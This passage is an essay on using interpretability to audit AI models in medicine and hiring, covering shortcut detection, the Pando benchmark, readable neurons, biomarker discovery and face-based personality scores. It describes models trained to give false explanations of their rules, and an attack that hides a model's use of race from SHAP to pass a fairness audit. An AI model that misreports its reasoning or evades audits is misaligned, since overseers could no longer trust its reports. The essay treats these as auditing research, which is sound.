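*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) found that SHAP highlighted the optic disc when applied to a model for detecting glaucoma, which a doctor would probably find reassuring. The researchers then took a model trained on images with everything but the disc blacked out, and slightly enlarged the visible area for one group of patients at a time. Enlarging it for the patients with glaucoma raised the AUC from 0.78 to 1.0, so the model was very sensitive to the size of the visible area. A model that uses whole photographs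 might not behave the same way, because they have no such artificial outline. But the SHAP map could not show whether the model was measuring the cup, the disc or something else in the same place.

SHAP was more useful for one visible shortcut on chest X-rays. When applied to a model that detects enlarged hearts, it highlighted pacemakers. Many people with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker, but the device does not cause the condition. Any doctor can understand the problem once somebody has pointed out the pacemaker.

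When Sourget and colleagues removed the lungs from the X-rays, models still detected several diseases well above chance. A radiology resident looking at similar images found only 2 of 35 cases. SHAP, an explanation tool, highlighted areas near the edge of the image, and the researchers could not see why the model would use them. They note that SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may miss a pattern such as scanner noise that runs through a whole collection.

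A developer can also make an attribution misleading on purpose. An attribution depends on choices such as which other people to compare an applicant with, and whoever controls those choices may be able to make a forbidden input look unimportant without changing any verdicts. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) cites an attack on SHAP that reduced the apparent importance of race by 90 percent, which let a biased model pass a fairness audit. Auditors can protect themselves by making those choices independently and by comparing verdicts between groups, since the attack doesn't change the verdicts.

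### Editing an X-ray

An edit gives more direct evidence than a map because the overseer can see how the model's answer changes. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, which edits a chest X-ray according to a short written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". It converts the X-ray into a compact list of numbers, adds some random noise, removes the noise step by step, guided by the instruction, and converts the result back into an image. Limiting the noise keeps the new X-ray close to the original.

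A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited images and judged 93 percent realistic. For six of the eight conditions tested, the requested finding appeared in 89 to 99 percent of images. RoentMod was less reliable at adding emphysema and lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both.

They then took X-rays with no recorded abnormality, used RoentMod to add one condition at a time, and ran four existing models on the images before and after. Adding a single condition changed the models' scores for all the others, whereas a model that recognises each condition separately should mostly raise its score for the added one. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the score for a hernia. Even in Ark+, the model with the fewest such effects, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to rely partly on general signs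 of illness.

This is strong evidence of a shortcut, but the edits did not always isolate the requested condition. An enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50 percent of images when the researchers requested most other conditions, and in 92 percent when they requested fluid in the lungs. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. RoentMod may also have made changes that human readers can't see, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, and a model could respond to those. A useful control would be to run an X-ray through RoentMod without adding a condition and check whether the scores still change.

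Edited images can also help correct a model. When Cooke and colleagues included them in training, the AUC for fluid in the lungs rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on X-rays from the same collection, and the AUC for hernias rose from 0.82 to 0.92. But because each edited image had only one added condition, the new model tended to underestimate a condition when another was present. RoentMod also needs a clearly defined condition to add, so researchers can use it to test a cue they already suspect, but not to find new ones.

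### When the model's own reasons are missing or false

Language models can also state reasons for their answers, which makes other tools harder to evaluate. An auditor who seems to have learned something from a model's internal numbers might have learned it just by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate these two sources of information.

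Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each copy learned a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the ten facts in the input. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts.

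An AI auditor then saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one explanation tool. It had to write down the rule, and a second AI applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The percentages below show how often this predicted the model's decision, with a margin of error of about two points:

| What the auditor received | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
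|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP is a variant of the gradient method that uses different rules to pass credit back through the network. The logit lens converts the numbers in a middle layer into words, as though that layer were the last. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the network influence one another.

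When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked best. When they were false or missing, only the gradient methods helped, by about three to five percentage points. These methods were better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the exact rule. For models that gave no explanations, an auditor using RelP scored 78.4 out of 100 for naming the right facts, compared with 61.6 using the ten decisions alone. When rules used four facts, accuracy was only 57 to 61 percent whichever tool the auditor had.

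Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. In the car-buying models, whether the rule used a fact accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most 2.3 percent of the variation in scores from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact it was reading. A model can encode information without using it, and gradient methods such as RelP do better because they measure how the output responds to that information. The autoencoders may also have been at a disadvantage because they came from existing work on Gemma and might have lacked features for rules the models learned later.

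A much simpler method did almost as well as RelP, the best tool for looking inside the models. A program was given the form of the rules and searched for ones that fitted the ten decisions. It reached 77.1 percent for models without explanations and 78.5 percent for models with false explanations, without access to the models' internal numbers.

Pando is also easier than the problem of imperceptible signals. Every fact in the input had a name, such as "colour" or "horsepower", and the auditor only had to find which ones mattered. If the best tool adds five points there, we should expect less from it when nobody has a name for the cue. But the auditor couldn't choose its own inputs, as a real overseer often can. Changing one fact at a time would probably have revealed many of the rules quickly.

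### Whether single neurons are readable

If people could read a network's individual neurons, the simple units that make up its layers, they might find a cue without having to suspect it first. For several years most researchers thought this was hopeless. In one image model, for example, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

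Two papers challenged that view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a language model's computation takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent more have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

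Part of the change comes from looking at how neurons affect the output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron that is active for prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

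In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers report that readable neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that others had hidden in a model by training it further. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Another problem is how many neurons an overseer would have to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, and as easy to describe and predict. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 models by measuring how many neurons each must keep active to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons in total, though a smaller share of the neurons they had. The largest Gemma 3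 model needed about twenty times as many for each token, or piece of text, as the smallest. So a description of every neuron would not by itself give an overseer a short explanation of a verdict. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break whole models into parts and towards more immediate safety work.

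Most of this evidence also comes from language models, whose neurons often respond to things that already have names. Cammarata reports similar success with an image model, in which 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design. But that model had learned to recognise things such as cars and dogs, and people can easily see what a set of car pictures has in common. A neuron in a medical model could respond only to one scanner's noise, and a radiologist looking at the X-rays that activate it most would see only ordinary chests.

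## Turning an unnamed feature into a claim people can test

Even when nobody can see what activates a neuron, software can compute its activity as a number for any X-ray. Researchers can compare that number with things they already know how to measure, such as scanner settings, the patient's age or the width of a blood vessel, and look for a description of what activates the neuron.

A description can sound right and still be wrong, so it needs testing. People understand a feature well enough to oversee its use when they can:

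1. predict how active it will be in new cases;
2. measure what it responds to without running the model;
3. say what produces it.

The pulse in a face meets all three standards, but many features meet only one or two. If people can predict a feature but can't measure it independently, they may not notice when the model starts computing it wrongly. If they can measure it but don't know its cause, they can't tell which conditions will make it unreliable.

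### From feature to measurement

Researchers can turn an unnamed feature into a testable claim in five steps:

1. Isolate the feature inside the model, and check that the verdict depends on it.
2. Propose a description in terms that people can measure.
3. Build a simple measure from the description alone, without the model's internal numbers.
4. Compare the simple measure's performance with the full model's.
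5. Test the measure on an independent group of people.

This procedure can expose a shortcut as easily as it can support a discovery. The invented pneumonia model, for example, relies on the fine noise of one hospital's scanner. Researchers might describe its main feature as "grainy images", calculate how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, and find that this one number predicts the label almost as well as the model does. They would then understand the feature, and the hospital would have a good reason to stop using the model.

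For step 4, one option is to calculate how much of the model's advantage over guessing the simple measure keeps:

share kept = (AUC of the simple measure − 0.5) / (AUC of the model − 0.5).

If a model has an AUC of 0.90 and a simple measure has an AUC of 0.80, the simple measure achieves 75 percent of the model's improvement over chance (0.30 / 0.40, since chance is 0.50). A high share doesn't prove that the two work the same way, because two methods can have the same AUC and rank different people wrongly. Researchers should also check whether the simple measure gives high scores to the same people as the model.

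### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. Pleiades, a model from the diagnostics company Prima Mente, analyses these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training data as a proprietary collection of human DNA with and without methylation. Methylation is a chemical mark on DNA that can change how active a gene is without changing its sequence.

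In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported what the model relied on. Prima Mente had trained the Alzheimer's classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. The researchers first found that they could recover both a fragment's methylation and its length from Pleiades' internal numbers, but this did not show which of the two the classifier used. They then broke the numbers into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

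The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. But fragment length has a plausible connection to biology. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools, and a typical fragment is the stretch around one spool plus a short linker, 167 DNA letters in all. When a cell packages its DNA differently, fragment lengths can change too.

To build a simple measure, Goodfire calculated seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of unusually short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates. The researchers repeatedly resampled the training group and kept only the 11 candidates that a selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 rounds. A weighted sum of these 11 then went to an independent test on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA. They repeated the procedure with other kinds of information:

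| What the simple classifier used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* puts the full model's AUC at about 0.82 to 0.83. If that figure applied to the same 25 people, fragment length alone would keep about 85 to 88 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. It may come from a different test group, however, and the confidence interval is so wide that the true share could be under a fifth. (GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports an 89 percent "success rate" for Pleiades, but this covers Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together and may not be an AUC at all.)

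#### Age and sample handling

Age is unlikely to explain the result, because the patients and healthy participants in the training data had similar ages and proportions of men and women.

Sample handling is harder to rule out, because the way a laboratory stores and processes blood might break up the DNA. The researchers therefore ranked regions by fragment length instead of using absolute lengths. Suppose three regions of one person's DNA have median fragment lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters. If rough handling shortens every fragment by 10 letters, the medians become 150, 155 and 160, but their order stays the same. Ranking would not help if handling affected some regions more than others. The test on OPTIMA gives further protection because those samples came from a separate collection. To explain the results, a handling fault would have to affect patients' samples differently from healthy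 people's in both collections.

The classifier also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. This counts against the idea that it responds to any degenerative brain disease, though it doesn't rule out a problem specific to the Alzheimer's samples. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder, and that establishing a biological cause would take laboratory experiments.

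Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire sells interpretability services, presents Prima Mente as a customer, and placed its own researchers in Prima Mente's team. On its promotional page *Life Sciences*, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. A sample of 25 people is small support for such a large claim. But the study did produce a claim that any laboratory with suitable blood samples can check without access to Pleiades. People can now measure the feature, but they don't yet know how well it predicts Alzheimer's or why.

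### Hundreds of features at once

Goodfire's researchers examined one model for one disease. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) automated much of the process and applied it to abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. Three existing models turned each scan, report and laboratory history into a list of numbers. A separate sparse autoencoder for each type of data then broke these lists into 4,285 features, 343 of them from images.

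The researchers tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years later, in 604,185 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 30,000 of these would pass by chance. They therefore divided 5 percent by the number of tests and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.0000000828. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which they call concepts.

A language model then tried to describe each concept. For an image concept, it read the radiology reports of 20 patients in whom the concept was highly active and 20 in whom it was inactive, and summarised in a sentence what set the first group apart. To test this description, the researchers asked the model to use it to sort 40 new patients, presented in shuffled order. They accepted the description if at least 75 percent of the answers were right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

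By this standard, 88.6 percent of the concepts from reports had an adequate description, but only 52.5 percent of those from images did. The test is good because it requires the description to predict new cases, though a description can pass while misplacing 10 patients in 40. The language model worked from the radiologists' words, not the scans, so it could describe an image concept only if radiologists tended to mention something associated with it. People may therefore be able to see a feature even if its description failed the test.

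Holland and colleagues report that radiologists could identify many of the remaining concepts by looking at the scans themselves, but they give no count and describe one case in detail. Concept I76 had no adequate description, yet it predicted later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. When radiologists examined the scans that activated it, they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. These were visible all along, but the reports didn't mention them consistently. A hospital could now measure bowel width directly and test whether it predicts sepsis as well as I76 does.

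#### The concept nobody has identified

Another image concept, I87, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other. The researchers covered small blocks in 15 scans to see when its activity dropped, and traced it to the area around the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. I87 is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither that operation nor the liver conditions the researchers examined fully explain its predictions. The researchers suggest that the image model may have learned to recognise a sign of disease that medicine has not yet described.

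That is possible, but I87 could also be a mixture of several known signs. For now, software can measure I87 in any suitable scan, but only by running the original image model. An overseer who found that a patient's risk score depended on I87 would know roughly where in the body to look and how often I87 had predicted illness, but not what to look for.

#### How well the concepts held up elsewhere

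The researchers ran the same models and autoencoders, without retraining them, on patients who had played no part in the discovery:

| Patients | Associations tested | Share that held |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same Stanford hospital | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| A community hospital outside Stanford | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals in other states | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The community hospital had nearly five times as many patients as the new Stanford group, which made weak associations easier to confirm. Laboratory results were missing for most Mayo Clinic patients, so the researchers tested only concepts from images and reports in that group. I87's associations held unusually often, with 91, 93 and 73 of the 96 confirmed in the three groups.

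An association can hold everywhere and still be due to a confounder. Fluid in the abdomen predicts liver cancer, for example, but a scarred liver can cause both. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, alcohol and up to ten other concepts, only 26.8 percent of the original associations remained. For fluid in the abdomen, 14 of the 68 associations remained, compared with 52 of 96 for I87. These figures depend on which concepts the researchers adjusted for, and they chose the cut-off for selecting those concepts partly by inspection. They also treated every scan as independent, though some patients had several, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

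The concepts seem to contain information that doctors' existing markers miss. For each of 21 diagnoses, the researchers built a predictive model from markers in the medical literature, then added ten concepts. The average AUC on held-out patients rose from 0.749 to 0.774. Dementia predictions did not improve, with an AUC of 0.871 before and 0.870 after.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

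The concepts in Glyph still depend on the models that produced them, but research on the retina turned what a network had learned into measurements that people could try to make by eye. Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, which eye doctors can't do. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained one on 84,743 photographs (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021), and the best networks have reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97.

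Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, investigated what such a network detects. They trained their own on a much smaller collection and got AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728 on two test sets. Attribution maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, but couldn't show which of their features mattered. So the researchers used software to alter photographs to make the network's answer more strongly "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

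They did not take these pictures as an explanation. They used them to write down 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, such as "men have more vessel branches", and tested all 14 on 100 new photographs. Nine passed. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five passed again. The table gives the size of each difference as a multiple of the ordinary variation between people (the standard deviation):

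| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Number of points where branches meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darkness of the area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 (not significant) |

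Every difference shrank in the second test. This is common when researchers select the most striking results from a small sample, because some of those results were partly due to luck. Without the second test, the size of the optic disc would have looked like one of the better discoveries.

The remaining differences are small. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes and the averages differ by 0.30 standard deviations, a randomly chosen man will score higher than a randomly chosen woman only about 58 percent of the time. The study also does not establish that the network uses these measurements. The pictures suggested them, but Delavari and colleagues did not report testing whether changing only the number of branches in a photograph changed the network's answer.

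The same approach could be useful where the answer isn't already in the patient's file. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) used it in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* to ask whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. They matched the two groups on age, ethnicity, disease severity and other factors.

### Teaching the differences to people

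In their 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to see the differences they had found. They showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs a man's retina and a woman's side by side, and asked which was the man's. Everyone then spent about 15 minutes in training, with a presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers, before taking the test again.

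| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People with no experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Choosing the man from a random pair is the task that AUC measures, so we can compare these results directly with the networks' scores. After training, people were about as good as the researchers' own network was on its harder test set and somewhat worse than it was on the easier one. They were far below the best network's AUC of 0.97.

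Years of experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, which people thought took long practice until researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature. Once novices knew what to look for, they quickly did as well as professionals. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

We can't tell how much the descriptions helped, though, because participants also got feedback on 50 pairs and may have picked up other cues from it. A comparison group with the same feedback but no descriptions would have settled this. The second test also came soon after the training, so it doesn't show whether people remembered what they learned.

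#### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess experts have also tried to learn from a machine. AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, cite work by Schut and colleagues in which grandmasters were the pupils and AlphaZero was the source of chess concepts beyond existing human knowledge. (This is a different Kim from the one who removed race from X-ray features.)

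A proposed extension would use a language model as a tutor that gives a concept a new name, works out what the player already understands, and sets puzzles just beyond that level. Such a tutor would be hard to evaluate because each player would get a different lesson, and if the concept is new to everyone, no human examiner can easily tell whether a player has grasped it. Language models could stand in for players to some extent, but the proposal still calls for measuring whether people get better at a real task. It also depends on a cooperative model, since a deceptive one might leave out something important.

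A convincing test would distinguish understanding a concept from remembering examples of it. A grandmaster could study positions that illustrate the concept and then face new ones, including some that look similar but where the concept does not apply. Other grandmasters would practise for the same time on ordinary positions. Answers are easier to check in chess because strong programs can play on from a position and show whether a move works. Checking a prediction in medicine may mean waiting years to see who becomes ill.

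An overseer can better test their understanding of a model by predicting its mistakes. Someone who knows that a network associates dense retinal blood vessels with men should expect it to misclassify a woman with unusually dense vessels. If the prediction holds on new photographs, the person has learned something about the network as well as about retinas.

### The performance that no description captures

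Even careful descriptions usually leave part of a model's performance unexplained. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study that combined known retinal properties, such as vessel angles and optic disc shape, to identify the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.779. Guessing would give 0.5 and a neural network reached 0.97, so the known properties achieved about 59 percent of the network's advantage over guessing. This comparison is rough because the photographs came from different groups of people.

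There are several possible reasons for the other 41 percent, and we can't tell from the AUC which ones apply. The network may measure the same properties more accurately than the researchers' formulas do, or combine them in a more complex way. It may add up many differences too small to be worth naming. It may use a real difference that nobody has thought of. Or it may rely on a shortcut, such as the type of camera at a clinic that treats more men than women.

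The most useful cases for finding out are those where the model and the simple measure disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both give a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 people:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple measure right | 780 | 20 |
| Simple measure wrong | 70 | 130 |

The model is correct for 850 people and the simple measure for 800. The whole difference comes from the 90 people on whom they disagree, where the model is correct for 70 and the measure for 20. Researchers can check whether those 70 people have something in common, such as the same clinic or camera, and look for the features that were most active in their cases. That may give them another description to test in the same way.

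They should also repeat the comparison at a new hospital. If the model's five-percentage-point advantage disappears there, it probably came from something specific to the first hospital, and the simple measure is the safer choice. If the advantage persists, the model may be detecting something real that nobody can yet describe. The hospital can then rely on the full model because of its results, or use the simple measure, which makes 50 more errors per 1,000 people but gives verdicts whose basis staff can check.

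## When a signal is legitimate, and what a certificate would have to show

People who call a signal legitimate may mean that it is good evidence for a judgment, or that it is fair to use for a particular decision. A hospital can know exactly what a model measures and still have to ask whether it should use the result.

A signal can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A camera measures heart rate well, and a nurse may fairly use the reading to check on a patient. An employer who used the same reading to reject candidates with a fast pulse would treat them unfairly, however accurate the camera. Few people would call it unfair for a clinic to analyse a cough for signs of COVID-19, but the recordings added little information beyond what a questionnaire provided.

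### The claims in a certificate

A certificate is a documented claim, backed by tests, that a feature is fit for use in a given decision. It would have to establish all of the following:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What interpretability can do |
|---|---|---|
| The system measures the feature reliably | Repeated measurements of the same person | Contribute, by isolating the feature inside the model |
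| The feature tracks what the developer says it tracks | Agreement with an independent measure, such as an ECG | Contribute, by suggesting what to compare it with |
| The verdict depends on the feature | The verdict moves when the feature changes | Supply the evidence |
| The verdict depends on nothing forbidden | A search for every forbidden influence | Contribute, but not settle the question |
| The other claims hold across groups and places | New tests on those groups, in those places | Contribute, by predicting where the model will fail |
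| It is permissible to use the feature for this decision | Law and moral argument | Does not bear on it |

Interpretability is most useful for showing that the verdict depends on the feature. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable test, in which researchers intervene on the parts of the model thought to produce a behaviour, then check that this behaviour changes as predicted and unrelated behaviour does not. For the Alzheimer's classifier, they could alter the nine features linked to fragment length and see whether the diagnosis changes, then do the same with nine unrelated features. Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability to be judged against simpler methods. An auditor who can edit the input directly may not need to look inside the model.

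Checking that a feature tracks what the developer says it tracks requires evidence about the world as well as the model. Interpretability work suggested that fragment length mattered, but only testing blood samples from other people could show whether it is associated with Alzheimer's. Similarly, examining the inside of an emotion detector cannot show that people who scowl are angry.

A certificate should also name the model version. Talenteria said it had updated its scoring since Privacy International's tests, and such an update could change what the verdict depends on.

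### Why absence is the hardest claim

One well-designed experiment can show that a verdict depends on a feature, but to show that it depends on nothing forbidden, a tester has to rule out every forbidden influence on every input. Nobody can list all the cues that might stand in for race or disability, least of all the ones that people cannot perceive.

Even for one known cue, a finite number of tests leaves some doubt. Suppose a tester edits faces to change their apparent race, and the verdict never changes in n edits. If the true rate of changes is p, the chance of seeing none is

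(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each edit independently has probability p of changing the verdict, the chance of seeing no change in n edits is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 edits without a change, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For a system that judges a million similar applicants, that still allows up to about 1,000 affected verdicts. The result also covers only the kind of edit the tester made.

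Small influences can also add up. Suppose 1,000 features each lower one group's average score by 0.001 points. A tester who examines them one at a time and ignores any effect below 0.01 would approve every feature, although together they lower the group's average by 1 point.

Orgad and colleagues call verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved", even when a model's weights are public. They are writing about AI safety, including hidden backdoors and the capacity to deceive, but the same difficulty arises in verifying that a hiring model doesn't use a forbidden cue. With hiring models the problem is often worse in practice, because most interpretability methods need the model's weights and vendors rarely provide them.

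One way around the problem is to restrict what the judge receives. A formula that uses only 11 statistics about fragment length cannot respond to anything else in the blood sample. Orgad and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that researchers should build models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. But a permitted input can still carry forbidden information. For example, if speech recognition makes more errors with some accents, the errors in a transcript can carry information about the speaker's accent.

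A developer could instead certify something narrower, namely which cues it looked for, by what methods, and how large an effect those methods would have detected. Comparing pass rates between groups would also put an upper limit on the total effect, whatever its cause. The developer could support these claims with evidence, which it could not do for a promise that the system uses nothing else.

### Personality scores from photographs

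*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) provides a hard case. The researchers used a neural network to score LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). All of them had graduated from leading US business schools between 2000 and 2023. The network was trained on photographs of volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. People may be able to see some of the facial differences, but the researchers expect the network to detect subtler ones too.

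They then compared the fifth of graduates whose mix of traits best predicted each outcome with the fifth whose mix predicted it worst:

| Difference between the top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the first job | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| The same, after adjustments | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pay growth up to the fifth year, after adjustments | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Time with the first employer | 20% | 37% |

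The adjustments cover race, age, attractiveness, business school, and properties of the photograph such as blur and glasses. The adjusted pay gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5 percent for men and 7.3 percent for women, so the differences between faces are not trivial. The scores were only weakly related to grades and test results, so an employer could learn something new from them.

#### How good the evidence is

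These averages are weak evidence about any one candidate. If pay follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread that Guenzel and colleagues report, a man from the top fifth will out-earn a man from the bottom fifth about 54 percent of the time, and a woman from the top fifth will out-earn a woman from the bottom fifth about 56 percent of the time. Both figures use the pay gaps before adjustments, which are larger, and most pairs of candidates are closer together than the top and bottom fifths.

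The pay figures are estimates that Revelio Labs, a data company, made from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows that faces predict what kind of job people get, but it cannot show whether they predict who earns more among colleagues with the same title and experience at the same firm.

The link to personality is weak too. In the network's validation data, its scores correlated with people's questionnaire answers at 0.14 to 0.36, accounting for about 2 to 13 percent of the variation in those answers. The traits also relate to each other differently in men and women. Conscientiousness and extraversion correlate at 0.70 among men but 0.03 among women, and conscientiousness goes with lower agreeableness in men and higher agreeableness in women. The developers trained separate versions of the network for men and women, and a score with the same name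 may not measure the same thing in both.

To check whether the scores were stable, Guenzel and colleagues compared two photographs of each of 273 people, taken about eight years apart on average. People whose scores differed by one point in the older photographs differed by 0.57 to 0.69 points, on average, in the newer ones. That is respectable consistency over eight years, but an employer would want more before rejecting somebody. They also report figures of 0.93 to 0.96 from a calculation that forces the fitted line through zero. These figures are almost no evidence of stability, because two unrelated sets of scores with an average of 0.5 and this study's spread would give about 0.94.

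It is also unclear why the scores predict careers. Guenzel and colleagues mention that genes and hormones affect both faces and personality, and that people's reactions to a face can shape its owner's behaviour. But employers may also prefer certain faces, and adjusting for attractiveness does not remove a preference for people who look competent or trustworthy. If that preference explains the result, an employer who adopted the scores would copy other employers' prejudices and learn nothing about how well candidates work.

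#### Arguments for and against using the scores

Supporters can point out that the scores are cheap and hard to fake. Applicants can find online guides to presenting a desirable personality in the game-based tests that many employers use, but they can't easily change their faces. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people might edit their photographs or even have surgery if such scoring became common. Employers also use the rank of a candidate's business school, although it too explains little of the variation in careers. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper impressive but noted that nobody can describe the five machine-learned traits in simple terms.

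Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compares the method to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and notes that earlier claims to read sexuality or criminality from faces drew wide criticism. The comparison is a good reason to demand strong evidence of what causes the correlations, though it doesn't refute them.

Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate using these scores in hiring. They call the practice "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form" because it judges people by features they can hardly change. A developer could adjust the software to pass equal shares of each racial group, but that would not help a White man who loses to other White men because of his face. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) report that people earn more when their scores suit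 their occupation, and warn about the growing use of such scores in industry.

On this evidence, the scores should not be certified for hiring, even setting fairness aside. They track personality poorly, and the study covers only one kind of graduate. A network that processes faces also has obvious access to race, sex and age.

### Judging people on what they can neither know nor change

Even if a better network did predict job performance from a photograph, it might be wrong to use it. But the fact that people cannot change their faces would not be reason enough. An airline may turn down a pilot with poor eyesight because the job requires good sight. Patients can neither perceive nor change the length of the DNA fragments in their blood, but they would want a doctor to use that information if it helped. The test is for their benefit, and they can refuse it or ask for a second one.

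Secrecy is a different problem because it prevents people from objecting. The diner who scowls at a menu because they forgot their glasses could easily explain the scowl, but only if someone tells them it counted against them.

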